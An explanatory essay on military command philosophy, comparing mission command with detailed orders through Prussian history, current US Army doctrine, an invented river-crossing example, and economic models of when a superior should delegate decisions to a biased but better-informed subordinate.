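# Mission Command and Detailed Orders: How Much Latitude to Give Those Who Carry Out a Plan

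## What are mission command and detailed orders?

In mission command, a military superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to choose the method. With detailed orders, the superior prescribes the method, timing and sequence, and expects close compliance. Most Western armies now say they practice mission command, which they trace to *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), a practice that the Prussian army and its German successors developed in the nineteenth century. The German term for command by detailed orders is *Befehlstaktik* ("tactics by order").

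Soldiers have argued over mission command and detailed orders for more than 150 years, because each guards against a different failure. Mission command leaves a subordinate free to respond to events his superior did not foresee, while a subordinate following detailed orders arrives where and when the units beside him expect him.

### What an order contains

*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrine manual on the subject, prescribes five paragraphs for an order: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supply, transport, medical care), and command and signal (who commands, from where, and how to reach them). The situation paragraph describes the enemy and the friendly forces nearby. The mission paragraph states in a sentence or two who does what, when, where and why.

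Most of the dispute concerns the execution paragraph. It opens with the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the conditions the commander wants at the end. It then gives the concept of operations, which outlines how the units' actions fit together, followed by each subordinate unit's tasks and the coordinating instructions. In those instructions, or on the map overlay issued with the order, the staff sets control measures such as boundaries between units, lines at which a unit halts or reports, timings, and limits on where the artillery may fire.

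The Army wants commanders to write the intent themselves, in a brief paragraph plain enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. It is meant to let subordinates keep working towards the result when the plan no longer fits the situation and no new orders arrive. William Slim, the British field marshal who commanded in Burma, recalled that the intention was the only part of an operation order he ever drafted himself.

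A mission order has these same parts but differs in following a rule about what to leave out. Under that rule, which was already in the U.S. Army's 1905 regulations, an order should contain everything beyond the subordinate's own authority and nothing more. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, laid down nearly the same rule in 1858, appalled by how much paper officers produced in the staff's annual war games.

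Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of April 1864, during the American Civil War, is a real order of this kind. Grant told Sherman to move against Johnston's Confederate army, break it up and push as far as he could into the enemy's interior, and left him "free to execute it in your own way". But he still asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible, and Sherman sent it within the week.

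### One bridge, two orders

An invented case shows the difference. A brigade has to get its tanks across a river before enemy reserves come down a highway on the far side. It sends a battalion (several hundred soldiers) ahead to seize a road bridge at a village called Holm. The battalion commander gives the main job to A Company, a little over a hundred soldiers in three platoons. His mission order, cut to its essentials, might run:

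> Situation: An enemy platoon holds Holm, on the west bank. Its engineers may have mined the bridge.
>
> Mission: The battalion seizes the bridge at Holm by 0500 so that the brigade's tanks can cross the river.
>
> Intent: The brigade must block Highway 4, east of the river, before enemy reserves reach it at about 0700. By 0500 the battalion holds a crossing that will carry tanks, and no enemy can fire on it.
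>
> Tasks: A Company seizes the bridge so that the tanks can cross. B Company clears the woods north of the railway to protect A Company's flank. C Company follows, ready to take over A Company's task.
>
> Coordination: The railway is the boundary between A and B Companies. Nobody shells a crossing site without the battalion commander's approval.

A detailed order for the same company might run:

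> A Company leaves the quarry at 0200 by the river road, 1 Platoon leading, and halts at the church at 0330. Artillery shells the village from 0345 to 0400. At 0400, 1 Platoon attacks along the main street while 2 Platoon fires on the far bank from Hill 62. At 0415, 2 Platoon ceases fire and 3 Platoon crosses the bridge and digs in 200 metres beyond it, facing east. A Company stays south of the railway and goes no further without orders.

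At 0410 the leading soldiers reach the river and find the middle span in the water.

Under the detailed order, the company commander has no instructions left that he can carry out, because the next one needs a bridge and he does not know what the bridge was for. He should hold the village, report and wait. That may work well. If the radio is working, the battalion commander can redirect him in a few minutes, and probably knows better than he does where the nearest bridging equipment is. If the radio is dead, the company waits in Holm while time runs out before a 0700 deadline that its commander does not know about. A careful battalion commander would have included a contingency ("if the bridge is down, go to the ford"), since a blown bridge is easy to foresee. But such clauses cover only the problems he thought of, and each one makes the order longer.

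Under the mission order, the company commander knows that the bridge was a means of getting the battalion a crossing that will bear tanks, free of enemy fire, by 0500. He has fifty minutes. He might send a platoon to look at a ford two kilometres north. The railway is a control measure that still binds him, and the ford lies across it in B Company's area, so he has to speak to B Company first. Or he might send men over the river in boats to clear the far bank so that engineers can work there. Under U.S. doctrine, he should consult the battalion if time allows, and otherwise act within the intent and report when he can.

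The clause that begins "so that" is the most important part of this order. If the battalion commander had written only "seize the bridge at Holm by 0500" and left the method open, A Company's commander could have carried out the order by capturing a ruined bridge.

The mission order has a weakness too, because it gives the company commander a test for choosing but doesn't tell him what to choose. He may send his men to a ford that cannot carry tanks just as the brigade's bridging vehicles set out for Holm. The U.S. Army lists river crossings (which it calls wet gap crossings) among the operations that may need detailed coordination and centralized control. So once the bridge is gone, the battalion commander has good reason to take back some of the decision, if he can be reached.

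### A scale with two ends

Few orders are purely of one kind. In the example, the mission order contained a boundary and a restriction on fire, and the detailed order left 1 Platoon's leader to decide how to fight his way down the street. The U.S. Army therefore has commanders set the level of control for each situation and keep adjusting it. Breaching a fortified line, crossing a river and landing troops by helicopter need tighter control because several units must act together within minutes. Pursuing a beaten enemy does not, and a commander who insists on close synchronization there may lose the opportunity. The level of control needed can also change within a single operation. A helicopter assault needs precise timing for the flight and landing, but much less for the ground fight that follows.

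The Army's list of considerations includes features of the task and of the people carrying it out. The task features are the enemy, the amount of synchronization required, the level of risk, the rules of engagement, and legal or ethical ambiguity. The features of the people are training, cohesion, trust and shared understanding. A commander can do little about the task features on the day of battle but can do a great deal about the people beforehand, which is why writers on mission command write so much about peacetime training.

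In American doctrine, subordinates must use initiative once their orders stop making sense, even in a tightly controlled operation. A superior who gives loose orders delegates authority but not responsibility, and he still has a duty to check on his subordinates.

### The Prussian quarrel, 1858 to 1906

The Prussian army came to mission command through peacetime training. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, draws on Stephan Leistenschneider's German study of the period and dates the beginning to a Cabinet Order of 16 December 1858. It was issued by Prince William, who had become regent that year for the ailing King Frederick William IV. The order criticized superiors who step in too early. According to the order, such a superior destroys his subordinates' joy in the service, prevents them from learning independence, and never grows beyond the habits of his previous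 post. Prussians later called the order the "Magna Charta of Independence". The passage that Stahel quotes is about morale and the development of officers, and doesn't discuss how to write a battle order.

Firearms were the more pressing reason. Breech-loading rifles made it ruinous to advance in dense columns, so the infantry spread out into skirmish lines. According to *Infantry Doctrine-4*, officers lost direct control in these lines, and sergeants and individual riflemen had to take on more responsibility.

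The opponents, led by Generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts and advocated *Normaltaktik*, or standardized tactics. They argued that infantry attacks had become so complicated that an army could bring mass and firepower to bear only if every unit had drilled the same forms. One adherent held that even excellent generals with intelligent subordinates would achieve little with troops who lacked fixed formations and firm rules for fire. The group accepted individual judgement only within those forms, and it also feared that officers would lose authority. Stahel thinks their concern is reasonable, and he seems right, since the U.S. Army now makes essentially the same case for tighter control of breaches and river crossings.

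The field manual of 1888 (some writers date it to 1889) officially adopted Roon's principles, but the argument continued. *Das neue Exerzierreglement für die Infanterie* (1906), an article in the German magazine *Die Grenzboten* about the manual's replacement, recalled that battalions could no longer advance in close order and that the 1888 text had stressed the skirmishing swarm as the main form of combat. The word *Auftragstaktik* appeared in German military publications only in the 1890s, after the manual, alongside rivals such as *Auftragsverfahren* ("task method").

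German officers then studied the Boer War of 1899–1902 and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 closely. In January 1906 the war minister set up a commission to write new infantry regulations. *Infantry Doctrine-5* describes its factions. Traditionalists under Hans von Plessen equated Prussian discipline with attacking heedless of danger, while reformers under the Bavarian general Karl von Fasbender favoured delegation. Von Bülow stood between them, accepting dispersed formations but rejecting Auftragstaktik. His position was coherent, since an army can disperse its troops without giving their leaders freedom to decide. The commission's work became the manual of 29 May 1906. According to Leistenschneider, this was when Auftragstaktik won the theoretical debate.

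Other accounts date the origin of mission command earlier. The U.S. Army credits the reformers who rebuilt the Prussian army after Napoleon beat it at Jena in 1806 (its manual gives the date as 1809). The Strategy Bridge traces the principle to the seventeenth century and Frederick the Great. Leistenschneider treats the post-Jena reforms as only a starting point. His dating is more persuasive, because a principle that had been Prussian custom for two centuries would hardly have needed a royal order in 1858 and then half a century of bitter argument.

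### Why historians keep the two apart

*Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy* recounts that after the Second World War, Western armies studied German successes, concluded that this style of command was central to them, and wrote it into their own doctrine. The historian Marco Sigg, who traced German practice from 1869 to 1945, argues against equating mission command with Auftragstaktik, and Stahel follows him.

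Part of the reason is that there was never one German original to copy. Sigg found that practice depended so heavily on circumstances that no single definition holds for all combat operations. Even nineteenth-century advocates such as Wilhelm von Blume and Sigismund von Schlichting warned against making independence an absolute rule. The method also relied on an officer corps that selected and trained men for boldness and considered doing nothing worse than doing the wrong thing. An army does not acquire such officers by adopting the vocabulary.

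The justification has changed too. Before 1945 the German army valued Auftragstaktik solely because it expected to fight better that way. Today's German army, the Bundeswehr, favours the principle chiefly because it suits the ideal of the "citizen in uniform", and it limits the principle by law, ethics and a duty to account for one's actions. Sigg advises treating the two as separate, since a historian who merges them either reads the modern meaning into the older idea or imposes an outdated idea on a modern army. A German success or failure in 1870 or 1940 is therefore only indirect evidence for or against what a Western army teaches now.

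### The current text

The U.S. Army defines mission command as its approach to command and control, one that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. The 2012 manual replaced the term "command and control" with "mission command", which the Army came to use for a philosophy, a staff function and a set of computer systems. According to the Army's announcement of its revised doctrine, *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019), the revision restored "command and control" to end the confusion and to match the usage of the other services and of allies.

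After the definition, the Army lists seven principles. The first, competence, was not among the six in the 2012 edition, and its addition makes plain that freedom depends on demonstrated skill. Mutual trust runs in both directions, because a subordinate who doubts that his commander will support him will not act. Shared understanding means a common picture of the situation and a common professional language, but the Army notes that it does not require people to arrive at identical solutions. Commander's intent and mission orders are the written instruments. Disciplined initiative is a duty as well as a permission. The subordinate must keep to the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then act within the intent. The last principle, risk acceptance, does not extend to gambling, which the Army defines as risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome.

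This text still appears to be in force. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) gives the same seven principles. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft compiled in March at the Army's European headquarters, still dates the manual to 31 July 2019, although it records newer editions of several other publications.

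Allied definitions of mission command differ more in vocabulary than in substance. British and Canadian army doctrine has advocated mission command since the 1990s, and the Bundeswehr's own term is *Führen mit Auftrag*, leading by mission. A Czech article, *Auftragstaktik* (2018), describes mission command as a style that NATO increasingly prefers, based on the German philosophy. The American manual implements a NATO standardization agreement on the command of allied land forces. The shortest version is in a 2012 white paper from the Chairman of the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, which includes only commander's intent, mission-type orders and decentralized execution.

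## Why leave the method to the subordinate?

The usual case for mission command starts from friction. Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian general who had fought against Napoleon, used the word in *On War* for whatever makes easy things difficult in war. He compared it to the troubles of a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of his journey by evening. At the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then the road turns hilly, night falls, and he is glad to reach the next station at all.

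Friction in a machine acts at a few points that an engineer can deal with, but an army consists of individuals, and any of them can cause it. Clausewitz pointed out that even the least important man in a battalion can hold it up, especially when he is tired or in danger. Chance also interferes. Fog keeps a battery from firing at the right moment or stops a report from reaching the general, and rain turns a three-hour march into one of eight hours. A planner can be sure that such things will happen, but he cannot know which ones, or to which battalion.

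The officer on the spot is usually the first to learn that part of a plan has failed. He can report and wait for new orders, but the confusion of war can delay or distort both his report and the reply. If he may not act in the meantime, the army stops wherever the plan has failed, and its commanders have more messages to answer as more goes wrong.

Clausewitz did not take this last step in his chapter on friction. There he relied on the general's strong will, which he admitted would wear down the army along with the obstacles, and on judgement gained from experience. Elsewhere he wrote that only an army's habituation to war could reduce friction. A general could accept all of this and still give his subordinates detailed orders.

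### Moltke's inference

Moltke drew the conclusion about orders. Gresham (2017), in *Conquering the Unknowable*, cites an 1890 interview in which Moltke named Clausewitz's *On War* among the five books that had influenced him most. He also had a practical problem, since Prussian officers already used plenty of initiative and often used it badly.

In *Strategy as Intent*, the management writer and military historian Stephen Bungay describes a memoir that Moltke wrote for the king in 1868, two years after he beat the Austrians at Königgrätz. Moltke excused two Austrian generals whose independent advance had exposed their flanks and helped him to win, because people have to take risks in the confusion of war. But he criticized the "lack of direction from above" during the campaign and the independent actions of subordinates, who had often got into difficulties and suffered needless casualties.

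Moltke gave his answer in the 1869 instructions for senior commanders. He told them to order no more than was strictly necessary and to plan no further than they could foresee, since events rarely let anyone carry out long, detailed directions in full. The higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each level below adding what it thought necessary. Subordinates had to understand the purpose of an order so they could keep pursuing it when circumstances forced them to act differently. He also repeated his 1858 rule about what an order should leave out.

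Explaining the purpose makes a short order safe. A general who shortens his orders without saying what they are for risks repeating the problems of the 1866 campaign.

Moltke wrote that no plan of operations extends "with certainty" beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. This remark is popularly shortened to "no plan survives contact with the enemy", but Moltke did not think planning was futile. The military historian Martin Samuels (2014) notes in *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)* that Moltke went on to deny that the conduct of war had ever become arbitrary.

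Bungay draws a wider lesson from the 1869 instructions. Moltke saw that the more firmly officers agree on what to achieve and why, the more freedom they can have over how. Most people, Bungay thinks, would put alignment (everyone working towards the same end) and autonomy at opposite ends of one scale, and so would give uncoordinated subordinates less freedom. Once the aim is agreed, each level tells its superior what it intends to do, which armies now call a backbrief. Grant's request to see Sherman's plan served the same purpose.

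This argument is convincing when the problem is disagreement about aims. It is less convincing when two companies agree on the aim but arrive at the same ford at the same time, which is why even mission orders set boundaries between units.

The purpose also has to be precise enough to settle a choice. Bungay imagines a salesman told to aim for 5% growth and a 15% margin, who is offered an order that would bring 6% growth at a 12% margin. If his instructions don't rank growth and margin, his superiors have left the hard decision to him. The order for the bridge at Holm has a mild form of this fault, because it requires a crossing by 0500, able to carry tanks and free from enemy fire, but doesn't rank the three requirements. A company commander who can have a ford under fire at 0500 or a safe one at 0530 has to guess, though the 0700 deadline for the highway helps him guess well.

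### Three gaps, and why the obvious cure can fail

Bungay's *The Art of Action* (2011) divides friction into three gaps. *Closing Implementation Gaps*, a review of the book in strategy+business, describes the usual response to each gap and Bungay's argument that these responses make matters worse.

The knowledge gap is the difference between what commanders would like to know and what they do know. Commanders usually respond by demanding more detailed information. Collecting that information takes time, during which the situation changes, and the people best placed to act spend that time writing reports. Samuels observes that too much information can also paralyze a staff.

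Commanders usually respond to the alignment gap, the difference between what they want done and what their units do, by giving more detailed instructions. Each added detail is another prediction that may prove false. When one does, Bungay argues, subordinates lose confidence in the rest of the order. Tactical Notebook has published an example from a 1907 article by the German writer Clemens Spohn. A major ordered to occupy a hill with his battalion and protect his regiment finds that he cannot do both, because covering the regiment's flank would mean leaving the hill. If his superior had ordered him only to protect the regiment, he could have used the hill or left it.

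The effects gap is the difference between what commanders expect their actions to achieve and what those actions achieve. Commanders disappointed by the results tend to impose tighter control. Moltke wrote in 1869 that a leader who takes over his subordinates' work adds to his own tasks until he can no longer do them, and loses the overall picture that only he can have.

Bungay's remedies are close to Moltke's rules. Bungay advises leaders to plan only as far as their knowledge allows, explain the intent and ask subordinates how they mean to carry it out, and then let them adjust within limits. The limits should be wide enough for real decisions but narrow enough that one mistake does not lead to disaster.

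Bungay goes too far if he means that more information, instruction or control always makes things worse. Samuels argues more carefully that closing one gap can widen another, in either direction. Orders that are too detailed widen the effects gap, because troops follow instructions that no longer fit. Orders that are too general for the troops who receive them widen the alignment gap, because subordinates cannot work out what to do. Detailed orders also do harm over time. They are written because troops lack judgement, but troops who only ever follow them never develop it.

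Delegation also saves time. Samuels reports a statistical analysis by the British military writer Jim Storr, which found that a side that decides twice as fast as its opponent is almost certain to win, even if its decisions are somewhat worse. If both sides decide at the same speed, the most likely result is stalemate, even when one side makes much better decisions. The finding holds only when decisions meet a minimum standard, and much depends on where that standard lies. Moving fast is also not enough. In Samuels's example, Rommel's rapid drive around the British southern flank in North Africa in November 1941 failed to unsettle the British commander and ended in a German defeat.

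### Samuels's eight approaches

Samuels (2012), in *Understanding Command Approaches*, turned the three gaps into three either/or questions: whether the superior knows more or less about the situation than his subordinates, whether subordinates should use initiative or do as they are told, and whether the superior intervenes when events go wrong. The answers combine in eight ways.

| Approach | Superior knows | Subordinates should | Superior intervenes | Samuels's examples |
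|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic Amateur | Less | Use initiative | Yes | Early stages of a large civil war, such as the English or American |
| Directive Command | Less | Use initiative | No | The German army's default for more than a century |
| Restrictive Control | Less | Follow orders | Yes | British army, 1914–16; American army, 1941–42 |
| Detached Control | Less | Follow orders | No | Perhaps modern Western armies in practice |
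| Directive Control | More | Use initiative | Yes | German commanders at the decisive point; perhaps D-Day |
| Umpiring | More | Use initiative | No | Perhaps senior British commanders before 1914 |
| Logistic Control | More | Follow orders | Yes | The Soviet army's possible aspiration in the 1980s |
| Neglected Control | More | Follow orders | No | Perhaps the Italian army, 1940–42 |

In 2012 Samuels called the second approach Mission Command. He renamed it Directive Command in 2014 to distinguish the theoretical type from the doctrine that armies profess. It is easy to confuse with Directive Control, in which a superior who has gone forward and knows more than the people around him steps in. On 14 May 1940, at the most vulnerable stage of the German breakthrough in the Ardennes, the corps commander Heinz Guderian visited his forward regiments, and then his army group commander, Gerd von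 Rundstedt, visited him. Both were checking on and pushing subordinates two levels down while still relying on their initiative.

Samuels considers Enthusiastic Amateur, Detached Control, Umpiring and Neglected Control dysfunctional in any kind of war. Umpiring and Detached Control look like delegation from outside, because the superior issues his orders and then stays out of the way.

An umpiring commander knows something his subordinates need but neither acts on it nor passes it on. Samuels's example is Sir Ian Hamilton at Gallipoli in April 1915, who felt unable to get involved when the landings under his subordinate Aylmer Hunter-Weston went wrong. Officers may umpire out of carelessness or out of tact, for instance when a commander and his subordinate hold the same rank. Umpiring differs from Directive Command only in what the commander knows, so he can slide from one to the other without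 changing his behaviour. Suppose the battalion commander at Holm has rightly left A Company alone, and then hears that the brigade's bridging vehicles are on their way to the village. He is umpiring if he now keeps quiet out of respect for the company commander's freedom.

Under Detached Control, the commander writes definitive orders from a poor knowledge of the situation and then leaves his subordinates to struggle with them. They know more than he does but may not act on what they know. An example is the company under the detailed order at Holm, waiting at the broken bridge while nobody at battalion asks how it is getting on. Samuels blames training that teaches superiors staff procedures by rote, and suspects that overly prescriptive manuals also contribute. An army could easily mistake Detached Control for mission command, since its senior officers can truthfully report that they do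 not interfere.

The typology sorts cases but doesn't test anything. Samuels hedges most of his examples, and his verdict on the four dysfunctional approaches follows largely from how he defined them. He also warns that real armies lie between the extremes, and that the knowledge question is ambiguous. It could refer to what the superior knows or what he thinks he knows, about either the local situation or the wider one.

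### When the superior knows more

That ambiguity matters a good deal for the argument from friction, which holds only if the subordinate knows more than his commander. He normally knows more about what is in front of him, but less about his neighbours, the reserves, the roads behind him and what the enemy is doing ten kilometres away. When the decision depends on those things, the argument points towards detailed orders.

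Moltke acted on this himself. During a complicated manoeuvre in August 1870, in the war against France, he bypassed two army commanders and sent detailed orders directly to several corps. He knew the road network and the positions of the formations better than his subordinates did. If each corps commander had chosen his own route, they would have blocked the roads, however able they were. Secrecy can also make detailed orders necessary, because a commander who keeps a plan from his subordinates to preserve surprise cannot expect them to improvise sensibly.

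Technology may be making such cases more common. *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019) says that higher headquarters' improving picture of the battlefield is pushing the U.S. Army towards control. *Modifying Situational Awareness* (Small Wars Journal) takes the opposing view that friction will persist more or less undiminished whatever the technology. Both can be right, because a headquarters can see a great deal and still misjudge it. NDU Press (2017) lists situational awareness, or knowledge of the current facts, separately from situational understanding among the things a commander needs. A general can see on a screen that a company has stopped, but the company commander knows why. The danger is that the general, seeing so much, believes he is practising Logistic Control when he is practising Restrictive Control. The British plan for the first day of the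 Somme in 1916 rested on a similar belief that superiors were better able to decide what lower levels should do.

Organization theorists have since built formal models of this exchange between local knowledge and central control.

### How predictable is war?

If a commander could predict the results of his orders, he would have little need of anyone else's judgement. Samuels suggests that the Soviet army thought commanders could do this, because it had learned from Marxism that war obeyed laws they could master.

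Scholars disagree about where Clausewitz stood. Alan Beyerchen argued that Clausewitz saw war as nonlinear, meaning that small causes can have very large effects and that the result depends on how two opponents react to each other, as in a wrestling match. Terence Holmes replied that Clausewitz considered detailed planning central to victory. Samuels tries to resolve the disagreement by comparing war to the weather, which is chaotic but can be forecast fairly well a few days ahead. Forecasters can also say with near certainty that winter will be colder than summer, though not whether it will snow on a given day in January.

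The analogy also shows when the assumption of unpredictability fails. Predictions are good over short periods and where the enemy has little chance to interfere, as on a march behind the front or in the first minutes of a prepared attack. They get worse as the enemy has time to respond. Moltke's instruction to plan no further than one can foresee allows for this, since a staff that can reliably foresee six hours may script those hours in detail.

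An army that overestimates how predictable war is will overrate what its headquarters know. Underestimating predictability is also a mistake, because the army may overlook the occasions when the superior knows better than the subordinate, and slip into Umpiring.

### Subordinates who cannot use the freedom

The argument also requires that subordinates be able and willing to act well. The German volunteers who attacked at Langemarck in October 1914 had two months' training and could do little more than charge in a mass. In the British 21st Division, raised early in the First World War, every battalion commander had come out of retirement, and nearly all the other regimental officers were newly commissioned. A general with troops like these may know less than they do about the ground ahead and still have to prescribe the method. Samuels accepts Restrictive Control in such cases because circumstances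 force it on the commander.

Detailed command is hard to abandon once an army has adopted it. William DePuy, later one of the U.S. Army's most influential generals, came out of the Second World War convinced that American troops avoided risk and could not take charge without orders, so he wanted detailed orders and close supervision. Even if he was right about those men, an army that follows his advice in peacetime gives the next generation no practice at taking charge. Commanders who want subordinates to take charge have to let them make mistakes, but Storr points out that a commander who expects to suffer for a subordinate's honest mistake will keep the decision for himself.

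## What does organization theory say about when to delegate?

The argument from friction rests on the assumption that a subordinate who understands the purpose will pursue it. Economists who study organizations drop that assumption. In their models, the subordinate knows more than his superior but wants something slightly different, so a superior who grants latitude gains the use of the subordinate's knowledge but must accept decisions that reflect the subordinate's preferences. Even a loyal company commander may care more about casualties in his company than the battalion commander does, or be more eager to reach the river first.

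### One road, four ways to command

Suppose a company is to advance along a ten-kilometre road. How far it should go depends on the ground and the enemy, which only the company commander can see. Let s be the right stopping point, on a scale from 0 (the start line) to 1 (the far end), with every value equally likely. The battalion commander's loss is (a − s)², where a is the point at which the company stops, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The company commander would rather stop at s + b, where b is what economists call his bias. If b = 0.1, he always wants to go one kilometre too far. Both commanders know this.

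Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, used this case as their main example of advice from a biased expert. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, trace the corresponding model of delegation to 1984 work by the economist Bengt Holmström.

The battalion commander can issue a fixed order. Because he doesn't know s, his best choice is the midpoint, 0.5. His expected loss is then the variance of a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

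The battalion commander can instead tell the company commander to report what he sees and wait for a decision. If the battalion commander believed exact reports, the company commander would add a kilometre to each. The battalion commander would then start subtracting a kilometre, the company commander would add two, and precise reports would soon mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that the subordinate can credibly report only a range that contains s, the value he observed.

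With b = 0.1, the company commander can report at most two ranges, below three kilometres and above. The battalion commander responds to the first by sending the company to 1.5 kilometres, the middle of the range, and to the second by sending it to 6.5. The company commander has no reason to lie, because if the right stopping point is exactly three kilometres, he wants to stop at four, which is equally far from 1.5 and 6.5. Three ranges would not fit on the ten-kilometre road, because each must be longer than the one before by 4b, here four kilometres. Even if the first had no length, the three would need 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 kilometres. Within a range of length w, measured as a fraction of the road, the expected loss is w²/12, so the expected loss from reporting is (0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.7²)/12, or about 0.031.

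Under full delegation the company commander stops where he likes. He is always off by b, and the loss is b², or 0.010.

Finally, the battalion commander can allow any stopping point up to a ceiling c. The company commander then stops at s + b if that is below the ceiling and at c otherwise. The expected loss is b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3, where the first term covers the cases where the ceiling makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − c)² = b², so the best ceiling is 1 − b. This is because, when the company stops at that ceiling, the battalion commander can infer only that s lies between 1 − 2b and 1, and 1 − b is the middle of that range. The loss is then b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0087.

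The same formulas give the expected loss at other levels of bias:

| Bias b | Fixed order | Report and wait | Full delegation | Delegation capped at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Full delegation beats the fixed order when b² is below 1/12, that is, when b is below about 0.29. On a ten-kilometre road, the superior does better to let the company commander decide how far to go than to guess, even if the commander always wants to go nearly three kilometres too far.

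Full delegation also beats reporting whenever reports carry any information. With N ranges, the loss from reporting is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which exceeds the b² lost by delegating for any N of two or more. Once b reaches 0.25, even two ranges no longer fit, and the battalion commander learns nothing by asking. Reporting is a poor compromise between ordering and delegating here because the information lost in a coarse report does more harm than a small bias. Using a more general model, Dessein (2002) also concluded in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a superior should delegate rather than consult unless the conflict of aims is large relative to his own uncertainty.

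### The ceiling as a control measure

In the road example, the best ceiling is a line at nine kilometres that the company may not cross. It changes where the company stops only when the right stopping point lies beyond eight kilometres, which happens in one situation out of five. If that point is between eight and nine, the line reduces the overshoot. If it is between nine and ten, the company stops short, but by no more than the kilometre it would otherwise have gone too far. The line therefore never does worse than full delegation. The battalion commander can draw it without knowing the right stopping point, because he needs to know only whether his subordinate tends to go too far or stop short, and by how much. If the company commander tended to stop a kilometre short, the right control measure would be a minimum advance of one kilometre.

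The ceiling falls as b grows. At b = 0.3 it is seven kilometres, and capped delegation still beats the fixed order, but unrestricted freedom no longer does. The ceiling reaches the middle of the road, and so becomes the fixed order, only at b = 0.5. A superior who distrusts his subordinate's judgement therefore has reason to narrow the subordinate's latitude long before he has reason to remove it.

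Economists have applied the same reasoning to trade agreements. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps*, worked out when it is best to let each government, which knows its own circumstances, set any tariff up to an agreed maximum.

Anesi and Seidmann found that when only a limited number of situations can arise, a superior can do better than a simple ceiling by also forbidding some options in the middle. Their example is a jury that may be unsure about a murder charge and tempted to compromise on manslaughter. The judge prevents this by allowing a conviction only on a charge that the jurors agree the evidence proves. They also cite the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, which, like other agencies, can typically only say yes or no. As the number of possible situations grows, their best rule approaches a simple ceiling.

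They also found that a superior can do better with a less expert subordinate. When b = 0.2, a company commander would like to go two kilometres further than he should. Suppose he can tell only whether the right stopping point lies in the near or far half of the road, and may stop only at 2.5 or 7.5 kilometres. He picks the option his superior would choose, because it is also closer to his own wish, and the expected loss is 0.021. A company commander with the same bias who sees s exactly loses 0.029 under the best ceiling, because he uses his finer knowledge to move the stopping point toward his own preference. At b = 0.1 the expert is the better choice.

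### Formal and real authority

Full delegation works in the model only because the superior does not overrule the subordinate's choice. When the company stops at 4.5 kilometres, the battalion commander can work out that the right point was 3.5, and he will be tempted to order it back. A company commander who expects that will go further still, so his position becomes as exaggerated as his reports would be. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme.

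Armies cannot easily give up the right to overrule subordinates, because a commander who delegates remains responsible for the result. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, the superior and the subordinate each may or may not learn which options are good. If the superior does learn this, he imposes his own choice. Otherwise he approves whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse, so the subordinate has real authority even though the chain of command has not changed.

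A subordinate's effort depends on how often he expects his choice to stand. Let E be the chance that the superior is informed, and suppose that the subordinate's chance of finding a good option is 1 − E. Suppose also that the two would choose the same option nine times in ten, and that otherwise the subordinate's choice is worth nothing to the superior. If the superior's best option is worth 1, his expected return is E + 0.9(1 − E)². If he is never informed, he gets 0.9. If he is informed 40% of the time, he gets 0.72, because he has discouraged his subordinate but is still often too uninformed to choose for himself. He does better than 0.9 only if he is informed at least about 90% of the time, even before counting his own effort. These figures depend on how sharply subordinates react to supervision, which cannot be determined from theory alone.

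A superior who would gain by not interfering still has to convince his subordinates that he won't. Aghion and Tirole suggest that being busy helps. In their model, a firm does best to give a manager more subordinates than he can comfortably supervise, because overload makes his promise not to interfere credible. Urgency has a similar effect, because a superior with little time can make only a cursory check. Over repeated dealings, he can also earn a reputation for overruling people only in important matters. Better communications weaken the effects of overload and urgency, because a headquarters with live video and a large staff has the time and means to look into decisions it would once have approved unseen.

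A superior's formal authority can also discourage a subordinate from sharing information. When their aims diverge widely, the subordinate may withhold what he knows, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. When their aims are close, he gains from informing the superior and may tell him more than an independent colleague would. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior should delegate decisions that matter little to him but a great deal to the subordinate, decisions on which he trusts the subordinate, and decisions so new that the superior has no relevant experience.

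### When two units must fit together

The strongest argument for detailed orders concerns units that have to act together. When a single company is on a single road, nobody else suffers from the company commander's choice. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that coordination requires a hierarchy of managers. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, gave his division managers wide authority and in 1923 set up a General Technical Committee where their engineers could exchange ideas and settle differences.

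*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models when a firm should delegate decisions and when it should centralize them. Two divisions each face local conditions that only their own manager knows. A division loses profit when its decision fits those conditions badly or is far from the other division's decision, and δ is the weight on the second loss. Each manager puts a weight λ on his own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's, so a manager with λ = 1/2 is impartial and one with λ = 1 cares only about his own division. The managers either exchange messages and decide separately, which is delegation, or report to a headquarters that decides for both.

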